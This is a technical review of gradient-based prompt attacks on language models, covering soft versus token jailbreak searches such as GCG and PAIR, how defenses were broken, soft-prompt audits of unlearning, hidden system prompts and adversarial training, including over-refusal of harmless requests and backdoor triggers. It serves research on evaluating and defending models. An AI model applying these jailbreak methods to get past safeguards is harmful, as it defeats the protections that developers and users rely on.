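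The continuous copy matters because most updates are too small to reach another token. In the example with tokens at 0 and 1, suppose each update moves the prompt by 0.1. A method that starts at 0 and rounds the prompt itself after every update returns to 0 each time. With a continuous copy, the updates add up, and the sixth moves the copy past 0.5, so the nearest token becomes 1.

Wen and colleagues designed PEZ mainly for harmless uses, such as finding a text prompt that makes an image generator reproduce a given picture. They found prompts with one model and used them in an image generator with the same text encoder. On one image collection, pictures generated with PEZ prompts had a similarity of 0.697 to the originals, compared with 0.408 for a soft prompt of the same length. The soft prompt had more freedom during the search, but this advantage did not carry over to the image generator.

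Another method, GCG (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*), uses gradients only to predict which single-token swaps would lower the loss. It then runs the model on a sample of these swaps and keeps the best one. This resembles attribution patching followed by real patches.

Zou and colleagues compared four methods on the chat model Vicuna-7B by asking how often each could make the model produce an exact target string:

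| Method | Role of the gradient | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | Trains a soft choice with Gumbel-softmax | 0% |
| PEZ | Updates a continuous copy of the prompt | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | Proposes swaps at one position, then tests them | 25% |
| GCG | Proposes swaps at all positions, then tests them | 88% |

PEZ evaluates real tokens at every step, so its score of zero can't come from rounding at the end. The search itself failed, as can also happen with straight-through masks. The difference between AutoPrompt's and GCG's results comes from where they look for swaps, not from rounding, since both test their proposals on real text. That difference is larger than the one between AutoPrompt and the relaxed methods.

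### A bound that works in one direction

Every text prompt is also a possible soft prompt, because its token embeddings are vectors like any others. For prompts of the same length, this means

lowest loss with free vectors ≤ lowest loss with real tokens

No text can reach a lower loss than the best soft prompt of the same length. This bound limits how well text can do when the best soft prompt fails, but we can't infer from a successful soft prompt that any text would also succeed.

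The bound is loose because free vectors include many that no text can produce. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which tests whether attacks can override a model's steering, also uses a narrower set, in which each soft token is a weighted mixture of real token embeddings. This set excludes vectors far outside the range of the vocabulary but still contains every real suffix of the same length, so the bound remains valid.

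Strictly, the bound applies to the best soft prompt, and a gradient search may not find it. The four possible test results therefore support very different conclusions about a text-only model:

| Result | What follows for text |
|---|---|
| Soft attack succeeds | Nothing directly, because the vectors may have no textual counterpart |
| Soft attack fails | Evidence against textual attacks of the same length, if the search was strong |
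| Token search succeeds | A textual attack exists |
| Token search fails | Little, unless the search reliably finds attacks that exist |

### Which attackers can use a vector

Researchers disagree about whether soft attacks belong in a safety evaluation. In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) study models that accept only text, and they want only prompts that someone could use. They also search in a continuous space, but project every candidate to real tokens before scoring it. *Reward Under Attack* (2026), which tests models that score the steps of a solution, moves from free vectors to real tokens because continuous embeddings "do not appear in real-world settings".

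Anyone who runs an open-weight model can bypass its vocabulary and insert embedding vectors directly, which a text interface doesn't allow. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that most threat models leave out embedding attacks because commercial interfaces usually require text, and argues that open models need a different threat model. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues make the same case in *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024). They found that embedding attacks produced harmful behavior more efficiently than token attacks or fine-tuning, and also recovered information that models had supposedly unlearned.

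A third argument applies even to closed models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares soft attacks to designing buildings for loads well above those expected in use. Text attacks reveal only the failures someone has found, so a tester may want to apply more stress than a user could. A model that withstands free vectors has a safety margin against text attacks nobody has thought of yet.

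The two sides mostly describe different attackers, so a success rate should be reported with the access the attacker is assumed to have. Soft attacks are directly relevant to open-weight models, but they aren't the worst case, because anyone who has the weights can also change them. In tests by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning was generally better than textual attacks at making safety-trained models comply. When users can only send text, a successful soft attack shows that the model can still produce the harmful answer, but not that a user can get it.

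Image inputs fall somewhere between text prompts and soft prompts. Models that accept images convert them into vectors that enter the language model much like a soft prompt, and pixel values are nearly continuous. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) optimized images against four open models and made every model produce toxic text in 100% of attempts. An ordinary user can upload such an image, although finding it in this way requires the model's gradients.

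### Soft and textual success on the same models

A soft attack with no textual counterpart might still predict how well a model withstands textual attacks. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, using 33 open models and 300 harmful requests. They combined six textual attacks and counted a success if any of 727 inputs drew a harmful answer. The combined attack took almost 29 minutes of computing per request, compared with about five seconds for an embedding attack.

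The soft success rates predicted the textual ones fairly well, with a linear correlation of up to 0.87. But sending the harmful request unchanged ranked models from different families better than embedding attacks did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This simple test needs about 50 or more requests to work well, because robust models answer so few of them. With fewer requests, the embedding attack ranked the models better.

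The soft success rate can correlate well with the textual one without being an estimate of it. Embedding attacks often had much higher success rates than plain requests, and a model can be ranked correctly even if its own rate is far off. The comparison also depends on the six attacks chosen, because stronger textual attacks could raise success rates against some models much more than against others.

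Che and colleagues found that the success of soft-prompt attacks correlated with the success of text attacks across 65 models trained to forget hazardous biology. They found no clear evidence of a correlation across nine models tested for resistance to jailbreaks, but nine models are too few to rule one out.

In the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, the soft attack had the highest success rate on both sets of harmful requests. Its rate was nearly the same for all four models, while the rates of the three other attacks varied much more. Two of those three search over real tokens. When all models score about the same on a test, a developer can't use it to tell which of them is safer against text attacks.

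### How gradient search compares with other attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the broadest comparison of attack types. It tests attacks on 12 published defenses. Some of the defenses target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes for someone else. The attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, an automated search in which a language model rewrites prompts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

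Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. They note that the space of prompts is vast and discrete, and that a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect.

For each defense, they chose the attack that seemed most likely to work, so their experiments don't provide a controlled ranking of attacks. Where they report results for both a gradient attack and reinforcement learning, the two are close. Against a defense that adds an optimized protective prompt, the gradient attack succeeded in 96% of cases and reinforcement learning in 98%. On a selected group of defenses, the human participants together succeeded in every scenario, while the automated text search succeeded in 69%.

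### When a failed search looks like safety

Soft attacks can make a text-only model look more vulnerable than it is. Token searches can cause the opposite error, making a vulnerable model look safe when they fail to find an attack. Carlini and colleagues described this problem in June 2023. The best token searches of the time had success rates of at most 8% at making Vicuna produce toxic text, either because the model was robust or because the searches were too weak to find attacks that existed.

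To separate the two explanations, they built test cases with known solutions. They ran GPT-2 on up to a million short token sequences placed before a passage of text and recorded outputs that occurred only rarely. They then tested whether each search could find an input that produced such an output. Because at least one such input was certain to exist, every failure was due to the search.

| Search | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
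|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA, which swaps tokens directly | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA, which uses Gumbel-softmax | 3.1% | 9.5% |

The relaxed search did worst, but ARCA also missed nearly 90% of the solutions, so avoiding a relaxation isn't enough to make a search reliable. The outputs in these tests were rare rather than harmful, and GPT-2 is a small model without safety training. Carlini and colleagues expected the searches to fail even more often on harder models.

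They also conjectured that a better search would find textual attacks on safety-trained models. The following month, Zou and colleagues published GCG, which achieved 88% exact matches on a version of Vicuna. The two studies used different targets, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the earlier failures clearly reflected the weakness of the searches more than the robustness of the model.

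The same mistake was still common in 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defenses, most of which had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. Its new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one defense against prompt injection, the published success rate was 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but an automated search that adapted to the defense reached 96% in the same setting.

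Token-search methods are still improving. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new algorithms that raised the best attack success rate on one safety model from 48% to 80%.

A low score should therefore come with evidence that the search was strong enough. *Reward Under Attack* searches over mixtures of tokens, gradually pushing them toward single tokens. This raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average score only from 0.287 to 0.352. The paper concludes that the model's size provides some defense, but a weak search could produce the same small rise. Running the search on cases where a high-scoring token sequence is already known would help distinguish these explanations.

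## Soft prompts as tests of what a model knows

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a model, such as instructions for making a pathogen or the contents of a copyrighted book. Retraining without the material is expensive, so they usually train the model further to make it less likely to give the unwanted answers, which is called unlearning. The model may then stop giving an answer that its weights still contain. To check, an auditor can optimize a soft prompt to make the model produce the answer, and treat success as a sign that the information is still there.

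An auditor who has the model's weights can use a soft prompt directly, so it matters little that projecting the prompt to real tokens usually breaks it. The difficulty is telling whether an answer came from the model or from the prompt.

### Recovering Harry Potter

In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 2 that Microsoft had trained to forget Harry Potter. They used 55 questions with short answers, such as the name of Harry's godfather. They added between one and 20 free vectors to each question and updated them with

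e ← e − α·sign(∇L)

where e is the soft prompt, α is a step size of 0.001, and L measures how unlikely the model finds a chosen opening. The opening was affirmative but left out the answer, in the style of "Sure, the answer is". After each of 100 updates, they let the model continue and looked for the right name. A question counted as answered if the name appeared at least once. In some runs, they also decoded text from the model's intermediate layers.

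| Model and method | Tries per question | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain question | 1 | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, plain question | 1 | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, plain question, random sampling | 100 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, best soft prompt, normal output | 100 | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, best soft prompt, all layers decoded | 100 per layer | 30.9% |

The last figure is close to the original model's 34.5%, but the original model had only one try. With 100 tries each, plain questions did about as well as the soft prompt's normal output, so much of the recovery came from asking repeatedly. The soft prompt did help on individual tries. When it triggered the affirmative opening, 9.7% of answers were right, compared with 3.6% for random sampling.

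Schwinn and colleagues also tested the attack on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. They trained Llama 2 on TOFU and then made the model unlearn part of it. The attack raised the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.28 or less to at least 0.49. This is weaker evidence, because a fluent answer with the wrong facts can share many words with the correct one. Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether the attack made the model produce more invented facts.

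### Room for the answer

The main objection to these audits is that a soft prompt has enough free parameters to supply the answer itself. Each vector in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 entries, so 20 vectors contain 81,920 trainable values, or about 1.3 million bits at 16 bits per value. The name "Sirius Black" can be encoded in fewer than 80 bits, even if each character could be any of 94 symbols.

Not all of this space is usable, because the model has to turn the vectors into text. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, measured how much is usable. They optimized soft prompts to make Llama models output random strings, which the models could not have memorized. One vector was enough for 150 random characters, or about 980 bits. A text token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits, so a single vector carried as much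 information as at least 65 tokens. Ten vectors produced more than 400 characters, and only limited computing power kept Chen and colleagues from testing further.

A soft prompt's spare capacity can supply an answer only if the optimization uses that answer. Chen and colleagues trained each soft prompt on the exact text they wanted the model to produce, so the optimization could encode that text in the vectors. In the Harry Potter test, the target left the answer out, yet one attacked model still named Hagrid's spider, Aragog, which is hard to guess in 100 tries. Adding vectors also made the attack less successful. With one soft prompt shared by all questions, success on normal output fell from 25.5% with five vectors to 16.4% with 20. If the prompts had been supplying the answers, more vectors should have helped. The Harry Potter result is therefore reasonable evidence that some knowledge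 remained, even though the same kind of attack can produce any text when that text is its target.

### Separating retrieval from insertion

One control is to train the soft prompt on some questions and test it on others. Schwinn and colleagues trained a shared prompt on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions, and it recovered 28.6% of the rest. When they trained on half, it recovered only 17.9% of the rest. These test sets had only about 42 and 28 questions, so a few answers can change the percentages considerably.

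Held-out questions don't rule out insertion completely, because a prompt can learn patterns that the questions share. Feng, Xu and colleagues found such patterns in TOFU in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025). They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model older than the dataset, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known. They changed the model's weights, but a soft prompt trained on the same questions could learn the same patterns.

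Researchers who tested models for factual knowledge encountered this problem earlier. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, optimized soft prompts that correctly predicted an additional 6.4% of the facts in a standard benchmark. They then asked if the prompts were learning from the training facts instead of helping the model recall what it knew. According to the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), optimized prompts can even "retrieve" facts from models with random weights, which contain no facts. For example, if most people in the training questions speak French, a prompt that always produces "French" will also score well on questions about new people.

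A model that never saw the data is therefore a stronger control. Chen and colleagues used this control on TOFU, comparing Llama 2 before it saw the dataset, after training on it, and after seven kinds of unlearning. They added vectors until the model produced the required answer. The original model needed 3.07 vectors on average, the trained one 2.95, and the unlearned ones between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. A successful soft prompt of this kind therefore does not indicate whether the model ever knew the answer.

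The number of vectors is a coarse measure because Chen and colleagues doubled it after each failure, and its spread was larger than its average. The number of updates or the remaining loss might separate the models better. Chen and colleagues also tried using the learned vectors themselves to tell the models apart. Their classifier fitted the untouched and trained models, but its results on the unlearned ones were inconclusive.

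A third control uses false targets. The auditor optimizes one prompt for "Sirius Black" and others for wrong names of similar length and plausibility. If the model still stores the fact, the true name should need fewer updates or fewer vectors. If all the names are equally easy to produce, the prompt is supplying the name. Random strings are an extreme version of this test, but they don't show whether a true name is easier to produce than a plausible false one.

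| Study | Training target | Held-out questions | Model that never saw the data | False targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues | Opening without the answer | Yes | No | No |
| Che and colleagues | 64 multiple-choice questions | Yes | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | The answer itself | No | Yes, on TOFU | Random strings only |

The most informative audit would combine the first row's target with the second row's larger question set and the third row's untouched model. An untouched model is available only when the facts are invented or newer than the model. For example, every ordinary language model has been trained on some biology.

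### Soft and text prompts on the same models

Che and colleagues made the broadest comparison and found that the success of soft and text attacks correlated across 65 unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. They trained one soft prompt per model to work on any question, so that success would reflect the model's knowledge rather than a forced answer. They also limited how far the prompt's vectors could move from the embeddings of an ordinary introductory sentence.

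The correlation was weaker for a separate text attack that the UK AI Security Institute kept secret from the rest of the team. For that attack, the clearest predictors were removing some of the model's weights and fine-tuning it on harmless text.

Feng and colleagues argue that optimized text can insert answers too. They examined an earlier attack that placed 100 optimized tokens before each question and reached almost 55% accuracy on about 1,300 biology questions with four options. The tokens can encode about 1,500 bits, and the answers the model got right amount to about 1,430 bits. But the attack optimized its tokens on fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to at most 20 bits. The calculation therefore shows only that the tokens could hold the answers.

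Feng and colleagues' experiment is more direct but still ambiguous. They trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorized the biology test, then used seven questions to optimize a text prefix on that copy. The prefix raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret this as evidence that the prefix inserted knowledge, but it may also have helped the model use biology it already knew, or choose among the letters A to D more reliably.

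Measured accuracy depends on the answer format. In another of their tests, an optimized prefix gave an unlearned model 53.9% accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but only 26.3% when they checked the text the model wrote. They recommend testing several formats and reporting an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack may add.

Unoptimized text avoids most of this problem. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) added Hindi filler text to biology questions, which raised accuracy to 57.3% in a model that had unlearned the material with the ELM method. The filler is unrelated to the correct options, so the knowledge must have come from the model. With another method, RMU, even probes of the internal activations found no meaningful information.

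Recent audits also search for revealing text automatically. *REBEL* (2026) rewrites harmless questions until an unlearned model leaks the answer, without access to its weights or gradients. A person can read the question that worked and see whether it contains the answer, which isn't possible with a list of vectors.

### Reading a soft prompt through its nearest tokens

Projection is also the obvious way to make a soft prompt readable, but *Prompt Waywardness* hypothesizes that the resulting text can be unrelated to the prompt's task. It tested this on GPT-2 Large with five classification tasks and 62 unrelated texts, some instructions for other tasks and some random sentences.

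Each search started at the embeddings of the chosen text and minimized

task loss + 0.01 · distance from the chosen text

The distance is the squared distance between the vectors and the text's embeddings, averaged over positions. The table compares these prompts with soft prompts of the same length and starting point that had no distance penalty:

| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Overlap with the chosen text |
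|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Movie reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One soft prompt that sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy projected exactly to an instruction about combining two facts. When prompts were made to project to a chosen text, the relative loss of accuracy averaged 1.6% if the text described the real task and about 1.4% if it was unrelated. The effect was stronger in larger models, but prompts of only four tokens were hard to keep close to the chosen text.

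The words that did change were sometimes related to the task. In two prompts for rating movie reviews, "terrible" replaced part of an unrelated text, and "Category" appeared in a prompt for sorting news. Such words can be clues, but a reader who doesn't know the task can't tell them from noise.

The searches deliberately stayed near a chosen text, so they prove only that misleading prompts exist. Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, found much the same without that constraint. They wanted to hide system prompts, the instructions that a company places before a user's message. They started from random tokens and trained a soft prompt to make Llama 3.1 8B respond as it did to the original instructions, such as "Reply with a pirate accent".

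The soft prompt worked. On one set of questions, its outputs had an average similarity of 0.82 to those from the original instructions, compared with 0.80 between two sets of outputs from the original instructions and 0.73 for outputs without the instructions. Yet most of the tokens nearest to the soft prompt were still the random ones from the start of training. The projected text was no more similar in meaning to the original instructions than random text was (0.26 and 0.24 with two distance measures, against 0.27 for random text).

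Pape and colleagues learned more by searching over real tokens for a readable prompt that reproduced the soft prompt's behavior. Similarity to the original instructions rose to 0.34, and fragments such as "pirate accent" appeared. In that search they tested what each candidate text made the model do, whereas projection compares only positions in embedding space.

The text nearest to a soft prompt can show which tokens the vectors lie closest to, and often where training began, but not what the prompt does. *Prompt Waywardness* gives the example of a company that ranks résumés with a soft prompt that discriminates against a minority, while showing customers a fair-sounding projection. Running the projected text as an ordinary prompt on the same résumés would show whether it produces the same rankings. Similarly, an auditor can't conclude that the model supplied an answer just because the answer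 is absent from the nearest tokens, since the soft prompt may still contain it.

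## Training against soft attacks: what carries over to real text

Developers also use soft attacks to make models harder to jailbreak. In adversarial training, a program attacks the model, the developer updates the weights so that the attack fails, and the cycle repeats. The attacks can use real text. For example, R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches for GCG suffixes (tokens appended to a request) during training. This search takes most of the computing time, so later methods instead make small changes to embeddings or internal activations.

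*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that one attack takes 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model in R2D2 and 20 in the paper's own method, continuous adversarial training (CAT). A whole training run takes 166 million passes with R2D2 and 234,000 with CAT. The saving in money is smaller. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of training the chat model Zephyr-7B at $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT. The 166 million figure seems to be based on a full search at every update, but R2D2 refreshes its attacks only at intervals.

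### The objective and its bound

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, state CAT's objective compactly. Apart from weighting factors, training minimizes the average of

log p(h | e + δ) − log p(r | e + δ) − log p(a | q)

where e stands for the embeddings of a harmful request, h for a harmful answer and r for a refusal. The first term makes the harmful answer less likely and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third rewards a good answer a to an ordinary question q, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse everything. Before each update, the attack looks for the perturbation δ that makes h most likely, subject to

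‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

The attack can move each token's embedding anywhere within a ball of radius ε. For Mistral-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to 5% of the average embedding length and ran the attack for ten gradient steps.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations between layers instead. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed the residual stream at four layers, with a separate bound on the perturbation at each. They expected this to reach unwanted behavior more directly, because later layers represent more abstract features than the embeddings do.

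### Fewer successful token attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points in the table. AutoDAN evolves handwritten jailbreaks, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request until it works.

| Attack success before and after CAT | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65.0% → 0.0% | 90.0% → 77.5% |
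| Gemma-2B | 70.0% → 5.0% | 12.5% → 5.0% | 27.5% → 15.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25.0% → 5.0% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40.0% → 40.0% |

The extra refusal examples alone don't explain the fall in GCG success. Training Gemma-2B on such examples with a related objective lowered GCG success by 2.5 points without perturbations and by 62.5 points with a single-gradient-step perturbation.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested plain refusal training for comparison. On Llama-3-8B, refusal training cut GCG success from 19.7% to 3.9% but raised PAIR success from 8.9% to 14.3%. Training with perturbations to both embeddings and activations brought the rates to 0.9% and 3.3%. On Llama 2, this method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes and about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

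The protection has limits even against soft attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the bound on the perturbation, the attack broke every model they had trained.

### Paraphrases get through

CAT hardly reduced PAIR's success on Mistral-7B and didn't reduce it at all on Phi-3-mini. MixAT addresses this weakness by changing where the soft attack starts. In about half of the training batches, it first rewrites the harmful request with PAP, a paraphrasing method based on persuasion techniques, and centers the ball on the rewritten prompt.

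Dékány and colleagues compared this with training on soft attacks alone, on paraphrases alone, and on both kinds separately. The table shows attack success on Llama-3-8B. The last column shows how many of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from the XSTest benchmark the model answered, as a share of the total.

| Attacks used in training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
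|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 45.0% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Soft only (CAT) | 7.5% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 52.5% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Both, separately | 20.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| Soft around paraphrases (MixAT) | 22.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |

The "at least one attack" rate counts a request as broken if any of the tested attacks succeeds on it. This matters because a real attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work. Different attacks break different requests. If two attacks each succeed on 10 of 40 requests, their combined rate can be anywhere from 25% to 50%, depending on how much their successes overlap. For the published CAT version of Zephyr-7B, no single attack exceeded 42.5%, but together they broke 70% of the requests. Adding attacks can raise the rate but not lower it, so it is comparable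 only between models tested with the same attacks.

Soft training helped against GCG but not PAIR, while training on paraphrases did the reverse. MixAT had the lowest combined attack success rate on Llama-3-8B, though its GCG rate was higher than CAT's. The paper's abstract reports combined rates below 20%, which holds for most of the models but not for Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B (52.5%).

The relaxation isn't the only reason soft-trained models fail on paraphrases. R2D2 trains on real tokens, yet for 77.5% of requests, at least one attack succeeded against its version of Zephyr-7B, compared with 67.5% and 70% for two CAT versions. Training only on real paraphrases also gave 77.5%. Training on any narrow set of attacks, soft or textual, seems to leave gaps in a model's defenses.

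Small differences between these rates mean little, because three rounds of attacks on the same CAT model gave combined rates of 70%, 40% and 55%. The XSTest score also varied, from 62.8% to 88.4% across three MixAT training runs on Zephyr-7B. But variation of that size cannot explain the fall from 98% to below 50% on Llama-3-8B.

### New text attacks in 2026

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested such models with an attack called inpainting. It starts from a harmful answer and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, to write prompts that would naturally lead to that answer. They also used Best-of-N, which tries many random alterations of a prompt. These are the success rates on Llama-3-8B for 100 harmful requests:

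| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with added GCG examples | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Inpainted prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Inpainted prompts with perturbation (DAT) | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Soft training almost eliminated GCG and Best-of-N successes but barely affected inpainting. Training on inpainted prompts without perturbations had nearly the opposite effect, much like the paraphrases in the earlier comparison. DAT's 32% may be optimistic for other new attacks, because its training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the test prompts. A larger perturbation ball is unlikely to close the gap, since Hu and colleagues set no bound on the size of CAT's perturbations and limited only the number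 of steps.

The variety and quality of the text both mattered. Raising the number of inpainted prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16 cut the inpainting success rate from 54% to 22%. With the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000 instead of the 16 most effective, the success rate was 61%.

A low average attack success rate can hide a weakness to attacks left out of the average. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to the training examples on which the soft attack worked best. One version of Llama-3-8B reached an average attack success of 0%, but it answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless requests. The average covers direct requests, handwritten jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but not PAIR or PAP. In the tests by Dékány and colleagues, those same four attacks succeeded about 3% of the time on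 average against a CAT-trained Llama-3-8B, while PAIR succeeded 70% of the time.

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried using soft attacks in training against prompt injection, then abandoned them. They added ten adjustable vectors to each injected text in the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. Across six settings, fixed text attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text alone. One setting also cut accuracy on difficult exam questions from 46.5% to 25.9%.

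However, an adaptive search with up to 800 attempts succeeded against the model with the 1.8% rate in 89.1% of cases. Chen and colleagues report no such search for the soft-trained versions, so the ranking could change under stronger attacks.

They switched to real text and had a language model refine each training injection over up to 240 attempts. With the training loss unchanged, this cut the adaptive search's success rate from 89.1% to 29.2%, and a new loss reduced it to 12.3%. The full method took 18 hours on 16 GPUs. For developers with that much hardware, the computation required no longer rules out training on text found by search.

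### What the ball leaves out

The ball around a prompt contains almost no other text. If ε is 5% of the average embedding length, the ball around one token of average length contains another such token only if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.998. A paraphrase falls outside the ball because it changes many tokens and usually the number of tokens. A GCG suffix also falls outside because it adds tokens.

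Projection would therefore normally turn each training attack back into the original request, as it did with the jailbreak vectors of Li, Fung and colleagues. Training on the projected attacks would then amount to plain refusal training, which barely lowered GCG success on Gemma-2B. The perturbations are useful in training even though they don't correspond to any text.

Since the ball doesn't cover textual attacks, any protection against them must come from internal features that soft and textual attacks both affect. Suppose a model gives each prompt a harm score and refuses if the score is above 0.5. The worst perturbation in the ball lowers a harmful request's score from 1.0 to 0.4, so training moves the threshold down to 0.2:

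| Prompt | Harm score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1.0 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Same request, soft perturbation | 0.4 | Answers | Refuses |
| Same request, GCG suffix | 0.3 | Answers | Refuses |
| Same request, disguised as a history question | 0.1 | Answers | Answers |
| "Tell me how to kill a Linux process" | 0.3 | Answers | Refuses |

The suffix fails after training because it lowers the same score that the perturbation lowers, although it was never in the ball. The disguised request still works because the model gives it a very low score for harm. The lower threshold also makes the model refuse a harmless question. Real training can change both the threshold and how the model computes the score, but the example reproduces the main pattern in the experiments.

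Fu and Wang offer a theoretical explanation for transfer. For a simplified linear transformer, they prove an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the training ball grows. But the inputs in their model are continuous vectors, which a matrix converts into embeddings. A small change to an input therefore makes a small change to its embedding, and a large enough ball can contain the attack. An attack that swaps or adds words isn't guaranteed to stay within the ball.

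Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT on models that had been backdoored to give harmful answers when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. They did not include the phrase in the LAT training. A separate model scored the answers for safety. For one trigger, the average score on triggered prompts was −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 with LAT. The perturbations probably activated some of the same internal features as the unseen phrase.

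To test this directly, researchers could record how soft attacks, GCG suffixes and paraphrases change a model's activations, and identify the directions that soft attacks share with GCG. They would then train two copies of the model with LAT, blocking perturbations along the shared directions in one copy and along equally many random directions in the other. If LAT protects against GCG through the shared directions, the first copy should resist GCG less well than the second, but the two should resist paraphrases about equally well. The soft attacks would have to be equally strong in both training runs, because weaker attacks would train the model less effectively. The copies would also need similar XSTest scores, since a model that refuses more requests of every kind will resist more attacks.

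## Tests that reveal the gap, and methods that avoid it

A researcher who has trained a set of masks can find most rounding problems with a few extra runs of the model. Many of the same tests work for soft prompts, with projection in place of rounding.

### Scoring the same solution twice

The first test measures the discretization gap on held-out examples by scoring the masks before and after rounding under the same conditions. This takes one extra evaluation. If training sampled the masks at random, the soft score should be an average over several samples, because training optimized the average. The researcher should also count the answers that change, because newly wrong and newly correct answers can cancel out in the average score.

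Counting the masks between 0.1 and 0.9 requires no model runs. A high count means many choices that training left open will depend on the threshold. The count should be compared with the size of the circuit, not of the model. In CodeLlama-13B, 500 undecided edges would be only 0.013% of all edges, but Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit there with 1,041 edges. The count misses cases such as the thousand masks of 0.01, so it helps to add up the values that rounding will remove. A high count can also be harmless, since most of Li and Janson's undecided edges turned out not to matter.

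Checking whether the rounded circuit still connects the input to the output also takes almost no compute. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) notes that its rounding rule doesn't guarantee such a path. Yu and colleagues' DiscoGP can search the graph after training and delete any part that the input or the output can't reach.

### Moving the threshold and the temperature

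Rounding the same masks at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 takes nine evaluations and no new training. In the three-edge example, masks of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 add up to the target of 1.2, so their error before rounding is 0. Afterwards it depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Edges kept | Error after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.44 |

Someone who tried only 0.5 would see a small gap and miss both the exact two-edge circuit and the collapse at 0.7. If the score hardly changes across the sweep, either the mask values are already close to 0 or 1, or the edges with values in between don't matter. The best of nine scores is partly luck, so the researcher should choose the threshold on one set of examples and report the score on another. The researcher should also report how the circuit's size changes across the sweep.

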